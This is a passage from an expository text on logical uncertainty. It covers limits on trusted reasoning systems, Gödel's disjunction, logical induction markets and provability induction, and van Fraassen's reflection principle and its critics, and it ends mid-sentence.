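- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
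- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They show that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest case, a system A judges whether computer programs always stop, and A itself always finishes. They write a program that runs A on its own code. The program runs forever if A judges that it always stops, and stops immediately otherwise.

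If A answered that the program always stops, the answer would be false. So if A is accurate, it never gives this answer, and the program stops. A person who assumes that A is accurate can prove this, but A can never output it. A also can't answer that the program fails to stop, since that would be false, so it has to abstain.

The general version also covers systems that may run forever or choose answers at random. Instead of asking A, the program takes as input another program P and an alleged record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always stops, the program runs P on this same input and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise it outputs 0 or an error message. If A is accurate, the program always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. But an accurate A can't reach that verdict about the program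 itself. If it did, then the program, given its own code and the record of that verdict, would have to give an output different from its own, which is impossible.

Trusting A can also save time. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps if A is accurate. Anyone who trusts A has a short proof of this, but A itself must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. The limitation remains even if A is allowed some errors. If A always finishes and gives probabilities that are never off by more than 0.25, there is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99, on which A always abstains.

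These results don't show that people reason better than the system. The person's proof uses the premise that A is accurate, and if that premise is false, the conclusion may be too. A can also prove that if A is accurate, the program stops. But it cannot assume its own accuracy and output the conclusion, because that would make the conclusion false. The visitor in Smullyan's puzzle is in the same position when told "You will never believe that I'm a knight", which other people can see is true.

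Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning counts a proof that relies on trust in A as a provably correct solution. If we count only proofs from premises that A also has, the person has no solution that A lacks. The result still matters for someone who defers to a more capable reasoner. If she is right that it never errs, she can know something it will never output. Training a new system to answer the original question doesn't remove the limitation, because anyone who trusts the new system can construct a new program for it.

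### Gödel's disjunction

In his 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could solve. He allowed that both might be true. Philosophers now call this conclusion Gödel's disjunction.

Suppose a machine could list all the arithmetical sentences that people could ever prove, given unlimited time and any new axioms they might come to recognize as correct. Suppose also that all these sentences are true. They would then be the theorems of a formal system, which would be consistent because its theorems are true. By the second incompleteness theorem, the sentence stating the system's consistency would be true but not on the list, so no human could ever prove it. Nobody could disprove it either, because it is true. If no machine could produce the list, then human mathematical ability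 exceeds that of any machine.

Gödel favored the first alternative. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued for it directly, claiming that people can see the truth of sentences a formal system cannot prove. The main objection, as Panigrahy and Sharan note, is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Gödel's argument from the certainty of axioms shows only that nobody can write down a system, recognize with certainty that it is correct, and also believe that it contains all of mathematics. Human reasoning might still follow the rules of some machine that nobody could recognize as sound.

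Feferman's theorem places every true arithmetical sentence in some sound extension of PA, but this doesn't rule out unsolvable problems, because we could get such an extension just by adding the sentence to PA as an axiom. The question is which extensions people could accept for good reasons. Under one strict rule, which Feferman also studied, a person may add soundness axioms along an ordering only after an earlier system in the series has proved that the ordering is well-ordered. A machine can list everything this rule allows her to prove, so if all of it is true, some arithmetical truths can't be proved under the rule. The same holds for any other rule that a machine could follow, if everything it proves is true.

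If people instead accept new axioms by judgment that no machine could reproduce, the incompleteness theorems do not show that any truth is out of reach. But a weaker reasoner would then have no mechanical test for deciding which of a stronger reasoner's axioms to accept.

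## Can confidence rationally run ahead of proof?

The standard laws of probability rule out a credence of 0.6 in a theorem. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Peano arithmetic then proves that it is, so this claim follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as it does from any other premise. *Logical Induction* points out that a perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of this digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

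The standard theory demands what philosophers call logical omniscience. It requires a credence of 1 in every theorem and 0 in every refutable sentence, however long the shortest proof or refutation. Although the theory allows uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, if PA proves or refutes a conjecture, anyone unsure which of the two a faster reasoner will find is incoherent by its standard.

The usual argument for the laws of probability is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

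The same argument counts against a person with a credence of 0.6 in a theorem she has not yet proved. She will sell for 60 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is true. Since the theorem is true in every logically possible case, she is certain to lose 40 cents. But it is harder to call her irrational, because anyone can see what is wrong with the bets on rain, whereas a bookmaker needs a proof to know that the bet on the theorem is safe. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that the demand to avoid such losses is implausibly strong, since a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the bettor doesn't.

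### Weaker demands for limited reasoners

The statistician I. J. Good raised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence that a limited reasoner could achieve. In later work, he studied credences that change through calculation alone. A chess player's credence that she is winning changes this way when she analyzes a position, even though she already knows the rules and can see every piece.

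Hacking's 1967 remedy was to apply the rule that B must be at least as probable as A only after the person has proved that A implies B. Someone who has not computed the digit of π may then be less sure of its value than of 1 + 1 = 2.

In 1983, Daniel Garber tried to explain how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the shift, they took this as strong support for the theory. A logically omniscient astronomer would have learned nothing from this, because she would already have known both the shift and everything the theory implies. Garber treated "the theory implies the shift" as a separate claim with its own credence, so discovering the implication could raise a person's credence in the theory. His model still required the reasoner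 to be certain of every truth of elementary propositional logic.

Under Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal, a person needs credences in only a limited set of sentences at a time, and those credences have to respect only the logical connections she can work out with her limited powers of deduction.

Relaxing the rules permits uncertainty about a theorem, but it may not settle how uncertain to be. Someone who gave every unproved theorem a credence of 0.01 until she saw its proof could satisfy Hacking's version of the rule, but her credences would be a poor guide to which conjectures are worth working on.

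### A market in mathematical claims

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for judging credences before any proof is found. Their paper *Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's credences as prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.75.

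Proofs come from a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The list could also be a public database where mathematicians submit proofs for a computer to check. In either case, some theorems appear only after a very long time.

The traders are programs too. On day n, a trader reads all the prices so far and places orders to buy or sell. It is efficient if the number of steps it takes to compute its orders is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³.

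Many shares have no settled value yet, so we value a trader's shares and cash separately in each possible "world". A world is a way of marking sentences true or false that agrees with the published list and obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if there is a limit on how low the value of its holdings ever falls, in any world still open at the time, but no limit on how high it goes.

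Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the sentence appears on the list. From then on, every share it buys is worth a dollar, so its profit grows without limit, while its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. If A is the statement that PA is consistent, then PA proves "A or □A", but if PA is sound, it proves neither A nor □A. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of □A at 30 cents cost 5 dollars. Once "A or □A" is on the list, at least one of A and □A is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars together. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this purchase every day.

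A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books. A trader with a proof can still win money from the market, but no efficient trader can win without limit unless it also risks unlimited losses.

### Why such a market exists

For any deductive process, there is an algorithm that computes a logical inductor. The construction in *Logical Induction* begins with a single trader whose program the algorithm can read. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices at which that trader cannot gain.

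Such prices exist because of a theorem of Brouwer's. If we raise the price of every share the trader would buy and lower the price of every share it would sell, keeping every price between zero and a dollar, the theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost a dollar and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm approximates these prices with fractions, closely enough that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ of a dollar on day n, and so less than a dollar in total.

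Brouwer's theorem applies only if the trader's orders change smoothly with the prices, and the definition of a trader requires this. Without the requirement, a trader could profit from the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price, by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and selling it at 50 cents or more, when it is false. A trader whose orders change smoothly must stop buying at some price before it starts selling.

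The algorithm guards against every efficient trader at once by merging them into one. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on, and scales the copies down so that their combined losses can never exceed two dollars. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, but the algorithm sets prices that prevent the merged trader from doing so.

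### Provability induction

The result that bears most directly on expected proofs is called provability induction. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that an efficient program can write down one after another, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be the price of φₙ on day n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n increases.

For a sequence of refutable sentences, the price goes to 0 instead. The sentences have to be quick to write down, but their proofs can take any amount of time to appear. If the proof of φ₁ takes one day, that of φ₂ ten days, that of φ₃ a hundred, and so on, the proof of φ₅₀ will take 10⁴⁹ days. The theorem still guarantees that from some point on, the price of each φₙ is close to a dollar by day n.

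The proof supposes that the theorem fails and describes a trader that could profit:

1. If Pₙ(φₙ) does not go to 1, there is some fixed margin, say 10 cents, such that the price of φₙ on day n is below 90 cents for infinitely many n.
2. The trader waits for one of these days and buys a single share.
3. It makes no other purchase until the deductive process has confirmed that sentence, which may take a very long time. The share is then worth a dollar, and the trader has gained more than 10 cents.
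4. It waits for the next low price and starts again.

The trader never has more than 90 cents at risk, and a thousand rounds earn it more than 100 dollars. Since there are infinitely many low prices, its profit has no limit, so it exploits the market. No efficient trader can do that to a logical inductor. (The full proof replaces this trader with one whose orders change smoothly.)

The algorithm cannot always be proving φₙ during day n, even though nothing limits how much computing goes into a day's prices. Some computable function r(n) bounds the total work the algorithm does by day n. Let φₙ be the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with g(n) or fewer symbols. If g grows sufficiently faster than r, Pudlak's bound on the length of proofs of φₙ implies that the algorithm could not even write one down by day n. But φₙ is short, so the theorem applies and its price still goes to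 a dollar.

Confidence in φₙ therefore comes from what happened to earlier sentences in the sequence, not from having seen a proof of φₙ. The earlier sentences matter because any efficient strategy that bet on their pattern would have made money if prices had not reflected it.

### A slow program and an unrigorous mathematician

Suppose that for every number n, a program runs for a very long time and then outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. PA can still prove it for any particular n, because a complete record of the run is a proof. These sentences are easy to write down, so provability induction applies. As n grows, the price on day n of "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" gets close to a dollar, even if the run will take millions of years.

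Even if prices don't yet indicate which of the three outputs will occur, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must eventually add up to about a dollar. If the total stayed above a dollar by some margin, a trader could profit by selling one share of each, since it would have to pay out on exactly one. Relationships between programs also constrain prices. If a second program gives an error message only for numbers where the first program outputs 0, then "the output is 0" must eventually cost at least as much as "the second program gives an error". If the output is 2 half the time and no efficient method can pick out when, the price of "the output is 2" approaches 50 cents. For the same reason, if nobody can efficiently predict very remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

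*Logical Induction* illustrates provability induction with the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced many striking formulas without rigorous proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. Ramanujan's claims stand for the sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, Hardy's slow checking stands for the deductive process, and Hardy's beliefs stand for the prices. After verifying enough of the claims, Hardy comes to trust new ones whose proofs are far beyond his reach.

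This gives a precise version of trust based on a track record, but the theorem assumes much more than a good record. Every claim in the sequence has to be a theorem. If one claim in twenty were false and no efficient method could identify which, the prices would go to 95 cents, matching Ramanujan's success rate, just as a credence of 0.9 matches the record of a mathematician whose conjectures have held up 45 times out of 50. The claims must also all come from one efficient program. If Ramanujan took up a new subject and his methods worked less well there, the theorem would guarantee nothing about his next few claims.

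A record can also mislead when the claims depend on one another. Suppose sentences come in groups of one, ten, a hundred, and so on. Each group is assigned a different remote digit of π, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digits, 0.5 is the right credence for each sentence. But if the group of a million turns out true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and the credences of 0.5 look much too low. They will look much too high if the next group, of ten million, turns out false.

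A logical inductor is well calibrated in a limited sense. If the proportion of true sentences among those it priced at about 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%. The proportion may instead keep swinging, and then the theorem guarantees only that it returns to near 80% infinitely often. So 45 successes out of 50 are weaker evidence if 40 of them relied on the same lemma.

### Trusting a system's consistency

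For any computable function f, consider the claim that PA cannot prove a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to this claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if f grows very fast, for example if f(n) is a tower of n exponents.

This follows from provability induction. If PA is consistent, each of the claims is a theorem of PA, since a finite search would confirm it. Each is also short, because it names f(n) without writing the number out. The limited assumption that led from □S to S was a claim of this kind.

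The same argument applies to ZFC, a stronger system than PA. If ZFC is consistent, a finite search would confirm that it has no contradiction of f(n) or fewer symbols, so PA proves this for each n. A logical inductor that learns only from theorems of PA therefore comes to trust that ZFC has no contradictions up to any computable length.

*Logical Induction* admits that these two results are unimpressive by themselves, since a reasoner who trusted every system until somebody found a contradiction in it, however long that took, would also satisfy them. A logical inductor does better when an efficient program lists only inconsistent systems. The day-n price of "the nth system is inconsistent" then approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by then. Inconsistency is an existential claim, so PA proves it whenever it is true, and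 provability induction applies again. The result does not extend to sorting every mixed list of consistent and inconsistent systems, which no program could do.

| Sentence | Where its price goes |
|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction of f(n) or fewer symbols | A dollar |
| ZFC has no contradiction of f(n) or fewer symbols, if ZFC is consistent | A dollar |
| The nth system on a list of inconsistent systems is inconsistent | A dollar |
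| PA is consistent | Somewhere strictly between zero and a dollar |

The last row differs because PA neither proves nor refutes its own consistency. Suppose the price of "PA is consistent" went to a dollar, so that the price of "PA is inconsistent" went to zero. A trader with one dollar could buy a share of "PA is inconsistent" when its price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, without ever spending more than the dollar. PA never refutes "PA is inconsistent", so there would always be a world in which all these shares pay out. In that world, the trader's wealth would grow without limit, so the trader would exploit the market.

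It is consistent to be nearly certain that there is no contradiction up to any length you can name but remain uncertain whether there is one at all. This is because, as Artemov points out, PA cannot rule out infinite "numbers". Some worlds consistent with PA contain a "proof" of a contradiction whose code is one of these numbers. No finite search finds such a proof, so these worlds cannot be ruled out by any number of failed searches, and they keep some probability in the limit.

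The same is true of any program that runs forever when PA cannot prove that it does. The price of "it will stop" never goes to zero, but the price on day n of "it will stop within f(n) steps" goes to zero as n grows. *Logical Induction* puts such programs in the "don't hold your breath" category.

A mathematician can reasonably be more confident than the market that PA is consistent. She thinks its axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, and if they are, none of those numbers codes a proof of a contradiction. The market's prices are based only on the list of theorems. If she adds consistency as an axiom, she can condition the existing prices on it. The new price of a sentence φ is the price of "φ and PA is consistent" divided by the price of "PA is consistent". These new prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged system.

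But that leaves the choice of axioms to her. In the limit, a logical inductor that learns from PA gives positive credence both to PA's consistency and to □⊥, the false axiom of the system U. More generally, if a formal system is written in the inductor's language and consistent with its axioms, the inductor's credence that all of the system's axioms are true stays above some positive number. So the inductor does not exclude a stronger reasoner's new axioms or an unsound reasoner's. Its guarantees about confidence before proof are strongest for a faster reasoner, whose theorems will eventually appear on the list.

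### A single conjecture

Someone deciding whether to believe the Goldbach conjecture wants a credence for one sentence today. The theorems about logical inductors describe long sequences, or the credence in one sentence in the distant future, but they don't constrain the credences on any particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if we set all its credences on day 23 to zero.

Every conjecture also belongs to many sequences. "The program outputs 17 for the number 32" belongs with the claims that the program outputs 17 for other numbers, and also with the claims that it outputs other numbers for 32. We might group the Goldbach conjecture with conjectures about primes that mathematicians have tested up to 10¹⁸, or with conjectures that have been open for more than two centuries. The proportion of theorems may be high in one sequence and low in another. In the long run, a logical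 inductor's prices have to reflect every pattern that an efficient trader could use, but a person with one conjecture must decide which sequence to judge it by.

If PA proves the Goldbach conjecture, the conjecture's price converges to a dollar. *Logical Induction* proves that no computable function can give, for every sentence, a bound on how long this might take. Suppose a computer could calculate a deadline for any sentence and any margin, such that if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of a dollar after the deadline. We could then decide whether a sentence φ is a theorem of PA by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin, and a day after its deadline, for which the price of φ is more than that margin below a dollar. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below a dollar,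 so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. But no mechanical procedure can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

Someone who watched the price of a conjecture rise to 97 cents would therefore have no general way to tell whether it had nearly finished moving. Similarly, provability induction guarantees that prices are accurate from some day on, but does not limit how late that day may be. In the comparison, Hardy will at some point have verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, but he cannot use the theorem to find out whether he has reached that point.

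The algorithm is also impractical. It finds each day's prices by trying possible lists of fractions until one works, and it adds more traders every day. It also cannot concentrate on the sentences that matter for a decision. This was Savage's original difficulty with the remote digit of π, where computing the digit might cost more than the prize.

Despite these limits, the theory has some use for somebody with an unproved claim. It shows that a high credence before proof can meet a demanding standard of rationality, which the older theory ruled out. But it cannot show that any particular credence of 0.97 meets that standard.

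### Learning general claims from their instances

In 1964 Gaifman generalized Gödel's view of his claim about the nonzero digits of π. If a claim is true of every number, a reasoner's credence in the general claim should tend to 1 as she sees more instances.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that Gaifman's condition conflicts with other reasonable ones. According to *Logical Induction*, they showed that no computable method can approach credences that satisfy Gaifman's condition, meet a very weak coherence requirement, and avoid certainty about sentences that have no proof or disproof.

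If we require full coherence in the limit, a short argument shows the conflict. For any computable method whose credences settle over time, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence R equivalent to "for every day, there is a later day on which the method's credence in R is below 0.5".

1. Suppose R is false. Then from some day on, the credence in R is always at least 0.5. This is a general claim with a finite check for each day, so by Gaifman's condition, the credence in it tends to 1. It also implies that R is false, so the credence in R tends to 0, which contradicts its staying at 0.5 or above.
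2. So R is true. The credence in R is below 0.5 on infinitely many days, and it cannot settle at any value above 0.5.
3. But R is itself a general claim. Each of its instances is a true existential claim, which PA proves. By Gaifman's condition, the credence in R should tend to 1.

Logical inductors are computable and coherent in the limit, so they cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition. If Gödel's claim about π is true, a logical inductor's credence in it tends to 1 if PA proves it, but settles below 1 if PA does not, however many cases we check. Similarly, for the slow program, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that the output for n is 0, 1 or 2, but it never approaches certainty that this holds for every n.

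Giving up Gaifman's condition seems more acceptable than giving up computability, since a person cannot follow a method that no computer could approximate. Coherence in the limit is also hard to give up, because without it the credences in a claim and its negation might never add up to 1. Still, giving up Gaifman's condition is a real loss for someone who thinks that enough confirmed cases should eventually settle a general claim, since no theorem guarantees that her credence in a true but unprovable claim will be high.

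### Acting before the proof arrives

FairBot cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it treats a likely but unproved claim exactly as it treats a very unlikely one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need degrees of confidence before any proof is available, and presents logical induction as one way to provide them. The agent's confidence would be the market price of the sentence "the opponent cooperates", which would change as proofs about the opponent's code appeared.

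However, a price does not determine what the agent should do. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer developed an alternative, called bounded inductive rationality, that starts from decisions and does not require a credence in every sentence of arithmetic. Their agent faces a long series of choices and receives a reward after each one. In place of traders, it has hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and specify the reward it should bring. The agent must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the specified reward.

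If the choices are bets on remote digits of π that no efficient program can predict, the agent learns to value a bet at its average payoff. A ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7 would come to be worth about 10 cents to it. This guarantee also concerns the long run, so it does not determine what the agent should pay for its first ticket. And the agent learns from the rewards it receives, so it can learn nothing from a bet on a conjecture until somebody settles the conjecture and the bet pays out.

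## Should a reasoner adopt now the beliefs it expects to hold after more thought?

A mathematician who plans to spend a year on a conjecture φ can already ask what she will think of it when the year is over. She might expect to end up with a credence of 0.9 if her main lemma holds and 0.3 if it fails, and consider the two outcomes equally likely. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for people in her position. Let P₀ be a person's present credence and P₁ her credence at some later time. Then for any claim A and any number r,

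P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

Supposing that she will later have credence r in A, her credence in A should be r. So her present credence should be the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The mathematician's credence in φ should therefore be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If she were certain that her credence would end up at 0.9, it should be 0.9 already.

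Van Fraassen called this principle Reflection, but logicians use the same word for the soundness scheme, so credal reflection is a clearer name. When a person's present and expected credences differ, the principle doesn't determine which one she should change. If the mathematician's credence in φ is 0.6 today and her expected credence for next year is 0.8, she may have underrated φ, or she may be too optimistic about her year's work.

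### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a set of bets. Suppose the mathematician has a credence of 0.6 in φ but regards her later opinion as irrelevant, so her credence in φ given that she will later reach 0.9 is still 0.6. Her present credence equals the average of her later ones, but she violates the formula. A bookmaker who knows this can make three bets with her.

1. Today he pays her 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if φ is true. They agree to cancel the sale if her later credence is not 0.9.
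2. They also bet 15 cents at even odds on her later credence. He wins if it is 0.3.
3. If her later credence is 0.9, he sells her a ticket on φ for 90 cents, which she will then consider a fair price.

| Bookmaker's gain | Later credence is 0.9 | Later credence is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets on φ | 30 cents | 0 |
| Side bet | −15 cents | 15 cents |
| Total | 15 cents | 15 cents |

The two tickets cancel out whether or not φ is true, so she loses 15 cents whatever happens.

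Similar betting arguments support conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. It says that a person who learns E should adopt the credence in A that she previously had on the supposition that E is true. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) explains why this similarity makes counterexamples to credal reflection worrying. If the bets don't show that violating credal reflection is irrational, it is unclear why they should show anything about conditionalization.

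*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the guaranteed loss in van Fraassen's argument depends on dubious assumptions about the bettor's infallibility. Without those assumptions, a person who violates credal reflection but follows conditionalization and the laws of probability is not vulnerable to a sure loss, while someone who updates by any rule other than conditionalization still is.

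### When the later self is a poor guide

The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who is certain she will take it tomorrow should not be 99% confident today that she can fly. Her opinion today is sensible even though a bookmaker could exploit the change, by buying tickets from her today for almost nothing that pay $1 if she can fly, and selling them back to her tomorrow for 99 cents each.

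Forgetting causes the same problem even when the person is rational. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows she will later forget this dinner and remember only that she eats spaghetti 10% of the time. Her later credence that she had spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but she should not adopt that credence now, because she can see the spaghetti on her plate.

Briggs concludes that a sure loss can come from either incoherence or self-doubt. An incoherent person might accept bets on rain and on dry weather that together cost more than they can pay out. A self-doubting person has coherent credences but suspects that some of her credences are or will be incoherent. The person who expects to take LSQ is rightly self-doubting.

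Briggs therefore adds conditions to the principle. A person should follow credal reflection if she is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that the evidence she learns will be true. With a few idealizing assumptions, including that she knows her own credences perfectly, this qualified principle follows from the laws of probability. Hardly anyone can be certain of meeting these conditions, so Briggs also gives a rule for people who cannot:

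P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. Briggs applies this to Patrick Maher's example of an eloquent magician who will report the result of a coin toss and convince her completely. She is 90% sure that he knows the result, and otherwise he will guess. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly, so her evidence will support only 0.95. Her later credence will be 1, so D is 0.05. On the supposition that he convinces her of heads, she should now have a credence of 0.95. The rule itself is just algebra, and the difficult part is estimating D.

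Sometimes the qualified principle gives advice that people resist. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs holds that if she expects the contrary evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her credence now rather than wait for it. The same applies to someone who has just finished a proof of a famous conjecture. Suppose that 80% of people in her position see their proof fail within three months and end up with a credence of 0.01, while the rest end up with 0.99. Her credence tonight should be about 0.21, however convincing the proof looks.

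Many critics compared their examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment. In reply, van Fraassen (1995) offered an argument that doesn't rely on bets and also applies to opinions too vague to represent with an exact number. Briggs reports Jonathan Weisberg's objection that van Fraassen confuses the opinions a person might arrive at with those she thinks she might arrive at.

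### What makes someone worth deferring to

The same formula describes deference to another person if we replace P₁ with that person's credence. In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons to defer to someone. A database expert has more evidence, and an analyst expert is better at judging what evidence supports.

The difference matters when the person who defers knows something the other does not. Suppose a better mathematician has a credence of 0.9 in φ, but you have just found a counterexample to a lemma she is relying on. Your credence should match what hers would be on the supposition that the lemma is false. If that is 0.4, yours should be 0.4 too. Adam Elga called a person whose opinion we adopt outright an expert, and a person whose opinion we adopt only after taking account of what we alone know a guru.

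A person's later self is an expert by Elga's standard if she forgets nothing and her judgment stays sound. In the spaghetti example, the later self is at best a guru, since she no longer has the evidence on the plate. A faster reasoner resembles Hall's analyst because it works out more of what the same axioms imply, and it also resembles a database expert because it has a longer list of theorems.

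Kevin Dorst, Benjamin Levinstein, Bernhard Salow, Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson proposed a weaker condition in 2021, which they call Total Trust. For any uncertain quantity X and any threshold t, it requires that

your estimate of X, on the supposition that the other person's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

They proved that this condition holds exactly when, for every decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the other person choose for you as by picking any option yourself. For example, suppose that a ticket worth a dollar if φ is true costs 70 cents. The mathematician's present credence in φ is 0.6, so she expects to lose 10 cents by buying the ticket and to break even by refusing it. There is an even chance that her later self will have a credence of 0.9, buy the ticket and gain 20 cents on average. Otherwise her later self will refuse it. The mathematician therefore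 expects to gain 10 cents by leaving the choice to her later self.

The condition has to cover every quantity, because agreement about φ alone is not enough. Suppose you think a colleague is too cautious. When she reports 0.9, you think the right credence is 0.95, and when she reports 0.3, you think it is 0.2. Your credence in φ is still at least 0.9 whenever hers is. But when she reports 0.9, she would sell a ticket for 91 cents that you would value at 95, so you would do better to leave a standing instruction to keep it in that case.

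Total Trust is equivalent to credal reflection when the person we defer to knows exactly what her own credences are. The two differ when she isn't sure, because learning her credences gives us evidence that she lacks. Total Trust then allows us to move beyond her opinion, as long as we would still let her choose for us.

### Reasoners who overlook implications

The usual defenses of these principles assume logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient person has no use for credal reflection about a theorem. Briggs's proof also assumes that a person has the right credence in φ conditional on each thing she might learn. But the mathematician may already know her lemma and notice only in June that it implies φ. Her credence in φ would then rise, although she had learned nothing that would change a perfect reasoner's credence. Someone who expects to notice such implications cannot be certain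 that she will conditionalize, so the qualified principle doesn't apply to her.

Total Trust is less affected, because it compares two sets of estimates without requiring that the second came from the first by conditionalization. In the example with the 70-cent ticket, the mathematician needs coherent credences only in the four combinations of φ being true or false and her later credence being 0.9 or 0.3. She can achieve this with simple arithmetic, without knowing whether φ is a theorem. But the laws of probability no longer guarantee that she should trust her later self, so she needs some reason to think that further work will improve her estimates.

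The economist Robin Hanson studied this question in 2003 for people he called "Bayesian wannabes", who would like to follow the laws of probability perfectly but cannot do all the calculations. Each person's estimate therefore contains an error, the difference between it and the estimate that perfect calculation from the same information would give. Hanson assumed that two such people would start from the same prior probabilities and that they agree their estimates satisfy a few easily checked consistency conditions. They can then knowingly go on disagreeing about a quantity only if they also disagree about their average errors. An average error is taken over all the information a person might have had, so anyone's private observations are irrelevant to it.

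If the mathematician keeps a credence of 0.6 after learning that a faster reasoner is at 0.9, then on Hanson's assumptions she must think one of them is biased on average. That is plausible if the other person has taken LSQ, but harder to defend if the other reasoner has the same axioms and more time, since extra time gives no obvious reason to err in one direction. But Hanson's result doesn't imply that she should move all the way to 0.9, and real people may not share priors.

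Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock had described a similar person, called Rational Joe. He sometimes misjudges his evidence but is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, so his present credence still equals the average he expects to have later. Briggs considers this match something of a lucky coincidence that arises because Joe doesn't know how he will go wrong. It may be more than luck for a reasoner who keeps thinking, because if she could foresee that her estimates would rise, she could raise them now, and only the errors she couldn't predict would remain.

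A related principle concerns people who are still working out what they want. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) model a person who examines an option more closely before choosing. They assume that her present valuation of the option equals the average valuation she expects to have afterwards, and they prove that under this and some other conditions she should expect to benefit from the closer look. They don't derive the assumption from how such a person thinks.

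### A logical inductor's view of its later prices

Logical inductors give the principle firmer support, because it follows from the requirement that no efficient trader can exploit their prices. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that an efficient program can write down, and for each day n let f(n) be some later day. *Logical Induction* proves that

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(price of φₙ on day f(n)) → 0 as n increases,

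where Eₙ is the inductor's estimate on day n. In the long run, its price for a sentence equals the price it expects that sentence to have later.

The estimate Eₙ is a combination of prices. On day 100, for example, it is the average price of the claims "the later price is above 0", "the later price is above 0.01" and so on up to 0.99. A bundle with a hundredth of a share in each claim pays out roughly the later price.

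To see why the two prices must agree, suppose φₙ costs 50 cents on day n but the bundle costs 60. A trader can buy a share of φₙ and sell a bundle, which leaves it with 10 cents. On day f(n) it sells the share, and the proceeds cover what it owes on the bundle. It keeps about 10 cents whether φₙ is true or false. If gaps of this size kept appearing, the trader could repeat the trade and profit without limit.

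This result concerns only averages, like the credence of 0.6 that the bookmaker exploited. The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor thinks on the supposition that its later price is high. Let q be the price φₙ will have on day f(n), and let p be a threshold. Let w be a weight that is 0 when q is at most p, rises steadily as q goes from p to p + δ, and stays at 1 after that. The margin δ can shrink toward 0 as n increases, and p can also change from day to day. The theorem states that in the long run

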